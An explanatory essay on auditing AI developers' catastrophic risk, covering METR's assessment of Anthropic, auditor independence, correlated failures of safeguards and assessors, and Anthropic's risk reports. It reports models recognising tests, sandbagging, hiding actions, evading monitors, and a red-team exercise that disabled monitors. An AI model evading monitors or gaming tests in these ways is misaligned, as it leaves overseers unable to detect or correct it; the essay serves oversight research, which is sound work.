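METR's access could support AAL-2 conclusions about Anthropic, at least in the areas the team has time to cover. Time may limit the team more than access does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and leave some areas unreviewed. He is probably right about a full audit of the company, but six people can still do a great deal if they choose a few questions and say clearly which ones they left out.

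### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much work it takes to answer even one question. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for a rating because faster research gives a company less time to notice a dangerous ability and add safeguards.

METR's work with Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, about eleven weeks. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, staff surveys and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews left out particularly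 sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

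Access to internal models can change an assessor's conclusion about the pace of AI progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. That position is untenable once Anthropic's internal models are included. An outsider limited to public products would have had a high risk of missing the change without knowing it.

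Even with this access, METR's estimate remained uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding because it had changed its mind several times as more detailed information arrived. An assessment that ended after five weeks might have reached a different conclusion.

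METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. But McCandlish said the information was commercially sensitive, and argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and make the risks worse.

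The safety argument for withholding evidence is plausible, because a working recipe for faster research would be valuable to any competitor. But there is also a commercial motive for withholding it, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence each reason covers. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Even so, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the board and sometimes to a regulator. An outside expert with clearance could then check METR's reasoning without publishing the recipe.

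The same project produced an example of limited candour. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one private indicator. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public sentence was not false, but it conveyed more certainty than the company had, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

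### When a model recognises the test

An assessor can test for the right problem and still miss it if the model behaves differently when it is being watched. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. PulseAugur's summary of METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the concern that evaluation awareness may weaken tests of the model's alignment.

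An assessor can be much more likely to miss a problem if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it takes to be real work and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it never recognises tests, an assessor who does 300 runs has a 0.2% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in only 0.2% of all tests, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 runs rises to 55%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the assessor would need about 1,500 runs, compared with about 150 if the model never recognised tests. If the model recognises every test, extra runs do not help.

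An assessor who can read the model's written reasoning can count how often it mentions a test. The model may recognise a test without writing so, which makes that count a minimum for how often it recognises one. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to use the model's inner workings to investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Training can cause a similar problem even if the model doesn't know it is being tested. Cotra notes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the model's conduct or taught it to do well on those benchmarks. An assessor should therefore keep some tests secret, as AVERI's enclave allows, and give more weight to records of real work, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report, which relied mostly on evidence from agents that were trying to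 complete a task.

Serious misbehaviour is rare in real work, so the assessor has to read large samples to find it. The best approach is probably to use real records to estimate how often a model misbehaves, and tests to find out what it can do, with staff trying hard to bring out its full ability.

### When the test is too easy

Tests also become poor at distinguishing models when every model does well on them. Suppose 95 of a test's 100 tasks are easy enough for any current model. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of the five hard tasks will score 97.5 on average, and a model with an 80% chance will score 99. The weaker model will match or beat the stronger one about 24% of the time. If all 100 tasks were hard, the scores would be about 50 and 80, and the weaker model would almost never come out ahead.

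This matters most when a developer's models are becoming dangerous, because hard tasks are expensive to write and stop being useful once models can solve them. A shortage of hard tasks is why METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide range. METR has since published a report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

When companies run out of tests, they turn to weaker evidence, such as asking staff whether a model could do their jobs. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey in its February risk report and thought that the results gave little information about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and its earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. People who enjoy using a tool may overrate how much it helps them, and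 a bigger sample would not correct that. An assessor who finds that a company now relies on staff opinions instead of tests should rate detection risk higher, even if the opinions are reassuring.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor who finds a problem still has to be willing and able to report it. In ordinary auditing, the audited company pays the auditor, who may worry about losing the client. The main assessors of AI developers avoid direct payment. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, though it accepts free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. It used most of them to analyse data.

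AVERI has a similar policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from leading developers and their executives but accepts credits to use the models of six companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It took no compensation for the Gemini pilot. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in audits because it insures AI risks, and employees of leading AI companies. Neither kind of donor has an obvious interest in lenient audits, and an insurer would lose money on them.

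Free tokens are probably a small threat to an assessor's independence, since an assessor who lost them could buy more. Access is a bigger threat because only the developer can supply it. METR left some material out of its report on four companies to protect working relationships, although none of the companies was paying it. Relying on donations therefore does not make an assessor independent if the developer can end the arrangement.

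The developers also choose their reviewers. The Reuters story reports that experts see this as a threat to independence, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. For example, if a developer could privately hire five assessors, each with a one in eight chance of missing a given problem, and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one of them missed the problem would be 1 − 0.875^5, or 49%. The published report could come from a competent and honest assessor and still have a detection risk about four times as high as it seemed.

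Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against this. Assessors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. According to MINT Research, Brundage has also suggested paying for audits from a pool funded by the whole industry. A pool would solve the payment problem only if developers did not control who received the money.

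Assessors should also count refused access against a developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Without this rule, a careless company gains by refusing access, because the assessor has less to criticise.

### What internal auditors can see

A company's internal auditors can see much of what outsiders cannot. They work for the company but report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Banks and listed companies commonly have internal auditors, and Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should too, since internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access and can work all year. They could follow an unreleased model from its first internal use, read incident records before anyone edits them for publication, and check whether a safety committee's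 objections changed anything.

An assessment team would examine three layers of the company. Testing the models gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce experts and the results go out of date fastest. Checking the surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, costs less and the findings last longer. Governance changes least, so an audit of who can approve a release may stay accurate for some time. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the layers, because auditors can then notice when a committee is approving releases based on poor tests.

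Internal auditors have limited independence because they depend on the company for their salaries, and they may find it hard to challenge a powerful founder. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief auditor inside the company bring in outside specialists and give each only the access they need. Restricting access reduces the risk of leaks, which grows with every person who can see sensitive systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about severe risks, but lets them decide whether that person is an employee.

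In the audit formula, internal audit counts as a control, like the developer's own monitoring. If a developer's other safeguards let half of all failures through, and internal auditors find half of those and get them fixed, control risk falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With an inherent risk of 0.8, residual risk falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

An assessor should test that claim before giving credit for it. The assessor can ask for everything the internal auditors reported to the board over the past year, see which problems remain open, and then investigate a few areas they never examined. If the developer says it has no internal auditors, the assessor can ask who else would have told the board about problems.

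## What if the three risks are not independent?

Multiplying inherent, control and detection risk gives the right answer only if each figure takes account of the ones before it. Control risk must be the chance that the safeguards miss the kinds of failure this developer would have, and detection risk must be the chance that the assessor misses the failures those safeguards let through. A rater who measures the three separately and multiplies the results will usually underestimate the overall risk, sometimes severalfold.

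### The formula with its conditions

Let F stand for a serious failure that would arise without safeguards, S for the safeguards missing it, and A for the assessor missing it too. Then:

AR = P(F) × P(S | F) × P(A | F, S)

P means "the chance of", and the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the three events affect one another. It equals IR × CR × DR if the rater keeps to the definitions. The usual mistake is to use the assessor's miss rate across all failures as the last term.

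The failures that get past a developer's safeguards tend to be harder to spot, so an assessor is more likely to miss them too. Suppose that half of a developer's possible failures are easy to spot and half are hard. The safeguards miss 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, or 20% on average, and the assessor has the same miss rates. If we multiplied the averages, we would conclude that both miss 4% of failures. But 95% of the failures that reach the assessor are hard ones, so the assessor misses about 36% of the failures that the safeguards let through. Both therefore miss about 7.2% of all failures (0.2 × 0.36).

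Control risk also depends on inherent risk. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) compares two firms that have identical controls, but firm A is inherently riskier than firm B. An auditor who looks only at the controls will give both firms the same control risk, but A's should be higher because A is likely to have more errors for the controls to catch. If the controls catch nine errors in ten and B has one error, B's control risk is 10%. If A has five errors, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Similarly, two AI developers could buy the same monitoring software and have very different control risks if one runs five times as many agents.

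### Why the risks rise together at an AI developer

A more capable model can raise all three risks. It can do more damage, METR's 2025 experiments found it better at evading monitors, and it may be better at recognising a test. A rater who does not know how capable next year's model will be therefore faces the same uncertainty in every factor. In this example, a modest model and a capable one are equally likely:

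| Next year's model | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Capable | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% |

Multiplying the averages gives 6%, but the average of the two products is 12.2%, about twice as much. Multiplying the risks for each possible model before averaging avoids this error.

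Commercial pressure can weaken a developer's safeguards and its candour at the same time. A company rushing towards a launch might stop logging what an internal tool does, to save engineers' time. Its monitors could not then flag the tool's actions, and an assessor arriving three months later would have no record of them. This argument is based on how companies work, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

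Using AI in oversight also links the risks. Copies of the same model may write a developer's code, review it and search the logs for the assessor. A weakness in that model could then cause the failure and keep both the monitor and the assessor from detecting it.

The risks can also move in opposite directions. In their safety frameworks, developers promise stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and a developer that keeps this promise has its lowest control risk where its inherent risk is highest. If the capable model in the table had a control risk of 0.2 and the modest one 0.6, the average residual risk would be 14%, while multiplying the averages would give 20%. A rater should therefore check whether the risks at each company rise together or move in opposite directions. When an assessor and a set of safeguards share weaknesses, though, multiplying the risks as if they were independent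 almost always gives too low a figure.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers met this problem in backup systems. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. A single flood can stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, which dates from 1975, represents such failures with one number, β, which here is the share of each pump's failures that come from a cause that stops both.

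Suppose 1,000 developers each have an inherent risk of 0.5, so that 500 of them would have a serious failure without safeguards. The safeguards miss 10% of these, or 50, and the assessor also misses 50 of the 500. If the misses were independent, the safeguards and the assessor would both miss the same five, which is 0.5% of the 1,000 developers.

If β is 0.2, a fifth of each layer's 50 misses, or ten, come from a common cause, so both layers miss those ten. Each layer also misses 40 of the other 490 failures for its own reasons, and both miss about three of the same ones by chance. Both layers miss about 13 failures in all, which raises audit risk from 0.5% to 1.3%.

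As a formula, with p for each layer's miss rate and q for its miss rate when there is no common cause:

P(both miss) = βp + (1 − βp) × q², where q = (p − βp) / (1 − βp)

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, q is 0.0816 and the chance that both miss is 0.0265. Multiplying by the inherent risk of 0.5 gives 1.3%.

| β | Share of the safeguards' misses that the assessor also misses | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
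| 0.05 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 1.3% |
| 0.46 | 49% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |

The middle column gives the correct detection risk for the formula. An assessor who misses 10% of all failures has a detection risk of 27% at this developer if β is 0.2.

Improving the safeguards and the assessor reduces audit risk less than the plain product suggests. If both halved their miss rates to 5%, the plain product would fall to a quarter of its value, but with β still at 0.2, audit risk would fall only from 1.3% to 0.6%. Cutting β to 0.05 and leaving both miss rates alone would bring it down to 0.7%, nearly as much. An assessor could try to reduce β by reading records the developer's monitors don't cover, instead of more of the records they do.

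### When AI checks AI

Nobody has measured β for an AI developer and its assessor. The closest evidence comes from panels of AI models that judge the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Each question already had answers from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their majority answer.

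The models made many of the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%.

Kohli expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

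independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Using different models as judges removes some of the overlap in their errors, but much of it remains. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight models together were worth 3.51 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

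Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply these findings to auditing in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They treat a developer's AI agent and an AI auditor as the two layers of the beta-factor model. The common causes are the technical parts they share, such as the underlying model, its training data, its filters and the computers it runs on. For instance, if an instruction hidden in a document hijacks an agent, it would tend to fool a monitor built on the same model too.

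Ghanem and Al-Bander's conversion gives a β of about 0.46 for a panel of nine judges worth two votes. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of deliberately different design. The 0.46 relies on rounding Kohli's result down to two votes, and the unrounded 2.18 gives about 0.42. The ten open-weight judges give about 0.22. A plausible range is therefore 0.2 to 0.5, if judging sentences resembles auditing. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison "indicative, not established". Kohli's models, which run from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind those of late 2026.

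If the common-cause model is right, extra reviewers of the same kind soon stop helping. At a β of 0.46, the share of faults that every reviewer misses is 10% with one reviewer, 4.9% with two, 4.65% with three and 4.64% with nine. But the evidence from pairs of judges also fits a model in which reviewers share misses because some faults are hard for everyone. Under that model, the share would be 3.2% with three reviewers and 0.94% with nine. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Only tests with three or more reviewers can distinguish the two models.

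Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, an assessor with entirely separate staff and tools may still miss the same hard cases as the developer.

The paper's main proposal is to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, what technical parts the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. In the paper's calculations, an outside firm that uses the developer's own model family catches 8.9% of the faults the developer missed, in the worst case among four kinds of fault. An internal team with a different vendor's model, a rule-based checker and tamper-proof records catches 51.6%.

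Those percentages mostly reflect the assumptions, which Ghanem and Al-Bander set by judgement, including a β of 0.9 for a shared model family. They warn against treating the figures as expected detection rates. Their model also assumes that human auditors cannot find anything themselves, so it is of little use for judging a METR employee who reads the logs. It is more useful as a warning about assessors who hand most of the reading to AI. Auditors could easily adopt its rule that, if they cannot find out which models and filters a developer uses, they should assume these overlap with their own.

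### What auditors learned before AI

Accountants have criticised the formula on these grounds since the 1980s. *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) recounts a critique by Cushing and Loebbecke (1983), who pointed out that the formula assumes no significant causal link between an error arising and the controls missing it. Meeting their objection means treating control risk and detection risk as the conditional terms of the full formula.

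Cushing and Loebbecke also raised the problem of how to combine the risks of many items into one. Suppose a developer has an audit risk of 5% for each of five kinds of failure. The chance that at least one goes undetected is 23% if they are independent (1 − 0.95^5) and only 5% if one cause produces all five. Dependence lowers the chance of at least one failure but means that several will probably occur together, which is worse for an insurer. A rater who combines the five risks needs a term for their overlap as well as the five separate products.

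Prinsloo also reports Waller's (1993) finding that the formula's order of events leaves out preventive controls such as safety training, which make inherent risk depend on the controls. Waller's sequence starts with prevention, followed by occurrence, detection by the controls and detection by the auditor. Waller added that splitting the risk into parts has little practical value when the parts depend strongly on each other, because the separate assessments then repeat the same information.

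Auditors may correct for much of this without being told to. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *The Audit Risk Model*, asked experienced auditors to assess the risks one after another. An auditor's earlier assessments substantially improved predictions of the later ones, which suggests that auditors were already making conditional judgements. In a study by Messier and Austen, summarised in *Journal of Accountancy*, 124 senior auditors and managers assessed eight cases, and their ratings of inherent risk and control risk rose and fell together.

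If the inputs are already conditional, multiplying them gives the correct result, and adding a beta factor would count the dependence twice. A rater who uses someone else's figures should ask how that person arrived at them. The experiments show that auditors adjust in the right direction, but don't establish whether they adjust by the right amount. These auditors also had long experience with similar companies, which no rater of AI developers has.

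Some auditors guard against dependence by setting inherent risk at its maximum. Dusenbury and colleagues think this is unnecessary when auditors make conditional judgements. If their judgements are not conditional, it may not be enough. With the two 10% layers above, setting inherent risk to 1 gives a product of 1%, still below the 1.3% that follows from a β of 0.2.

Srivastava and Shafer (1992) interpreted the numbers differently, using belief functions, which let an assessor leave part of a judgement open when the evidence is thin. An assessor might give 0.6 to "the safeguards work", nothing to "the safeguards fail" and leave 0.4 undecided. The plausibility of failure is all the weight not placed against it, here 0.4, even though no evidence suggests a failure. According to *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, they showed that each term in the auditors' formula can be read as such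 a plausibility.

The arithmetic stays the same, but a high result then means a lack of reassurance instead of evidence of danger. This would help with developers that publish almost nothing. For example, a company caught switching off its monitors might get a belief in failure of 0.7 and a plausibility of 0.9, while a company nobody knows anything about would get 0 and 1. The plain formula gives only the plausibility, so the unknown company looks slightly worse. Giving both numbers would show a customer that one company has a bad record and the other has none. Belief functions do not remove the problem of dependence, because multiplying plausibilities requires separate pieces of evidence.

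### When the developer reacts to the assessor

The risks can also depend on each other because a developer that expects a thorough inspection may take more care or hide more. Shibano (1990), whom Prinsloo also discusses, objected that the formula helps auditors find honest errors but does not account for companies that try to deceive them.

*Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process* (Cook, 1996) credits Fellingham and Newman (1985) with the first model of an audit as a game between the company and its auditor. The company chooses high or low effort on its controls, and the auditor chooses whether to check that effort before giving an opinion. In some of their numerical examples, neither side settles on a fixed choice, and the risk of a wrong opinion depends on both strategies.

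A simplified game with invented figures shows why. A developer saves $2 million by neglecting its safeguards but loses $10 million if an assessor catches it. An in-depth investigation costs the assessor $1 million and always catches neglect, and each catch is worth $5 million to the assessor. If the assessor always investigated, the developer would never neglect its safeguards, and the investigations would waste money. If the assessor never investigated, the developer would always neglect them. In the stable outcome, the assessor investigates 20% of the time, so the developer breaks even on average when it neglects its safeguards. The developer neglects them 20% of the time, so the assessor breaks even on average when it investigates. Neglect occurs and goes undetected in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of cases.

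If the penalty doubles to $20 million, the assessor needs to investigate only 10% of the time to deter the developer, but the rate of neglect stays at 20% because it depends on the assessor's costs. Undetected neglect therefore rises to 18%. Halving the cost of an investigation to $500,000 works better because it cuts neglect to 10%.

In the formula, control risk becomes a function of detection risk, and a rater cannot set one while holding the other fixed:

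AR = IR × CR(DR) × DR

Cook notes a drawback of such models, which is that they assume both sides calculate perfectly and know each other's costs. A real developer may also protect its safeguards for reasons unrelated to assessors. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

Cook extended the approach to an auditor who has to look for both honest mistakes and fraud. In this model, cheaper in-depth testing reduced fraud, but cheaper routine testing could increase it, and measures that cut undetected errors could increase undetected fraud. An assessor of an AI developer could face a similar trade-off if cheap automated scanning of transcripts replaced interviews about what the transcripts leave out. The formula therefore needs separate detection risks for mistakes and for concealment.

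Assessors react to incentives as well. In the model by Gao and colleagues, an auditor works harder when someone is more likely to check the audit afterwards. Let e be the share of bad cases that the auditor's effort catches, and a the chance that a later check exposes one that the auditor missed. Then:

AR = P(bad) × (1 − e) × (1 − a), where e = P(bad) × (L/k) × a

L is the auditor's loss if the check exposes a mistake, and k sets how burdensome effort is. Suppose that half of all cases are bad and L/k is 0.8. If a is 0.5, then e is 0.2 and audit risk is 20%. In the model, abolishing the later check raises audit risk to 50%, because the auditor also stops making any effort. If the auditor's effort stayed the same, audit risk would rise to only 40%.

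Gao and colleagues compare a government inspector, who commits in advance to a fixed amount of checking, with a fellow professional, who decides how much to check after seeing the audit and forming a private view of it. The inspector's commitment leads to lower audit risk unless the professional's private information is good. Few people outside the companies know enough to judge an assessment of an AI developer, which favours a fixed commitment for now, such as repeating one assessment in five.

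The model assumes that the auditor cares only about effort and punishment. This is probably unfair to METR, whose staff have other reasons for doing the work. The assumption would fit better if assessment became a business with many competing firms.

### When a rough product is good enough

One defence of the plain product is that raters can use it to decide where to look, even if the number is wrong. Prinsloo's review of the research similarly concludes that auditors should use the formula only for planning. The evidence that it guides planning is mixed. Mock and Wright (1999) studied the files of 74 manufacturing clients and found only a limited link between the risks auditors assessed and the tests they planned, and the plans changed little from year to year. Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen found a significant effect in the papers of one of the four biggest firms, reported in *Evidential Effort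 and Risk Assessment in Auditing*, but warned that combining the risks into one figure can lose information.

The product of the three risks is still a good guide to where effort should go when dependence inflates every risk by roughly the same factor, because the ranking stays the same. It fails when the overlap differs between risks. Suppose that theft of a model's weights has an inherent risk of 0.5, and that separate people and tools look for it, so β is near 0. Sabotage by the developer's own models has an inherent risk of 0.2, but models of the same kind do the monitoring and most of the assessor's reading, so β is 0.46. If every layer misses 10%, the products are 0.5% for theft and 0.2% for sabotage. Correcting for dependence leaves theft at 0.5% but raises sabotage to 1%. A rater who relied on the products would direct most of the effort to theft, which is the smaller risk.

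The product can also be enough for a yes-or-no decision if it is far enough from the threshold. Two layers cannot both miss a failure more often than the better layer misses it alone, so audit risk cannot exceed IR multiplied by the smaller of CR and DR. If inherent risk is 0.5 and each layer misses 10% of failures, that limit is 5%. If the layers tend to miss the same failures, audit risk is between the product, 0.5%, and 5%. A board that accepts any risk under 10% can go ahead without knowing β, but a board that requires less than 1% needs to know it. An insurer does too, because its price would vary tenfold across that range. Raters who have not measured the overlap should publish the range.

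Measuring the dependence between the risks means testing the layers together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, note that aviation certifiers test the whole system for system-level faults, but cite a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI examine only the model and 3% examine the full system. They trace the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, to an inadequately reviewed change in the control software and pilots' lack of training in the errors it could cause.

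For an AI developer, a third party could plant problems without telling the monitoring team or the assessor, and count how many both miss. If each misses 10% of 200 planted problems, the expected number of joint misses is about two if the layers are independent and about five if β is 0.2. Five or more joint misses would occur only about one time in 20 if the layers were independent, but only about 60% of the time if β were 0.2. With 1,000 planted problems, the expected counts are ten and 27, which are hard to confuse. Planted problems are probably easier to spot than real ones, so even a careful test may underestimate the overlap.

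## How do developers rate themselves, and do reviewers agree?

An AI developer knows more about its models and safeguards than any outsider, but it also has the strongest motive to think well of them. Its self-rating is useful only if it publishes enough of its reasoning for others to find the mistakes. The most detailed published self-ratings are Anthropic's risk reports, which assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of the reports.

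### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models of that summer, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible", leaving out cases in which a person sets out to do harm. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) made three main claims about Opus 4: it had no consistent dangerous goals, it could not carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught, and its generally good conduct and the company's safeguards dealt with most of the remaining risk.

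In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same verdict, "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered sabotage alongside other dangers, including AI that automates research and help with chemical or biological weapons. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that staff used heavily for coding. Anthropic had seen the model misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they did. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

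Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It counts a model as misaligned if something in its reasoning would seem clearly objectionable to a well-informed, reasonable person or would conflict with the principles Anthropic trains it to follow. The report covers events up to July 15 and includes Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and considers somewhat more capable than its best public model at the time.

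The February and August ratings measure slightly different dangers. The February report on Opus 4.6 included the possibility that models "make more innocent mistakes" when the stakes are high. The August section excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic gave the narrower danger a higher rating, so the increase is probably real, but the two verbal ratings don't show how large it is. thezvi also objects that the narrower definition leaves out much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July, when the agents did most of the harm incidentally while pursuing something else.

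### One argument from evidence to verdict

In August, Anthropic wrote its argument on misalignment almost as a calculation. It divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some might be unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of situations, so testing ought to reveal it. The rest might be unknown and dependent on context, so that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is:

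chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The last term is close to control risk, and the first two together are close to inherent risk, except that the models have already had safety training. The total risk is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic then makes a series of claims, most of which fill in one of the terms:

| Claim | Anthropic's rating | Main support |
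|---|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong covert abilities | Unlikely | They do badly in tests of hiding their reasoning or disguising their actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | The misbehaviour seen so far served the task at hand or was not systematic |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments in training bad models on purpose, the training process, alignment tests |
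| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that depends on context | Low, with less confidence than claim 3 | Mostly the company's experience |
| 5. Safeguards would stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | A model would have to plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once |
| 6. Safeguards would stop harm from pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Chiefly the lack of covert abilities in claim 1 |
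| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Yes | Eight routes to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or a model copying itself out of the company |

An eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a very low risk overall, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. thezvi points out that the eighth claim would have ruled out "very low" anyway, since the overall risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

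Invented numbers can show which claims matter most:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Chance of catastrophe if nothing stops it | Share safeguards miss | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 2% | 10% | 40% | 0.08% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 20% | 1% | 20% | 0.04% |
| Total | | | | 0.14% |

More than half of the total comes from pervasive misalignment, although Anthropic considers it very unlikely. If the chance that it exists were 20% instead of 2%, the total would rise to 0.86%.

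Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence, and rates pervasive misalignment "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, each starting from even odds, the odds are 0.25 and 0.54. If the four lines are independent, multiplying their odds (0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25) gives about 0.018, or a chance of 1.8%, which would justify "very unlikely". If all four repeat the same information, the chance stays at 20%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because experience with earlier models and tests of current ones share a weakness, which is that a model that recognises tests could pass both. thezvi adds that evaluation awareness would distort the tests most when the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters.

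thezvi also rejects claim 6, because misalignment that went undetected in testing is unlikely to meet safeguards that work against it. That seems right, but it matters less. If safeguards missed 90% of the harm from pervasive misalignment instead of 40%, the total in the example would rise from 0.14% to 0.24%.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail without Claim 1. The best outside evidence on it comes from METR (2026), in which a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The safeguards therefore work only as long as models do their hard thinking in writing and the writing is honest. Worryingly, thezvi reports that Anthropic disclosed in August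 that it had often let its training process grade the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write whatever earns good grades.

### The filter that was off for eleven months

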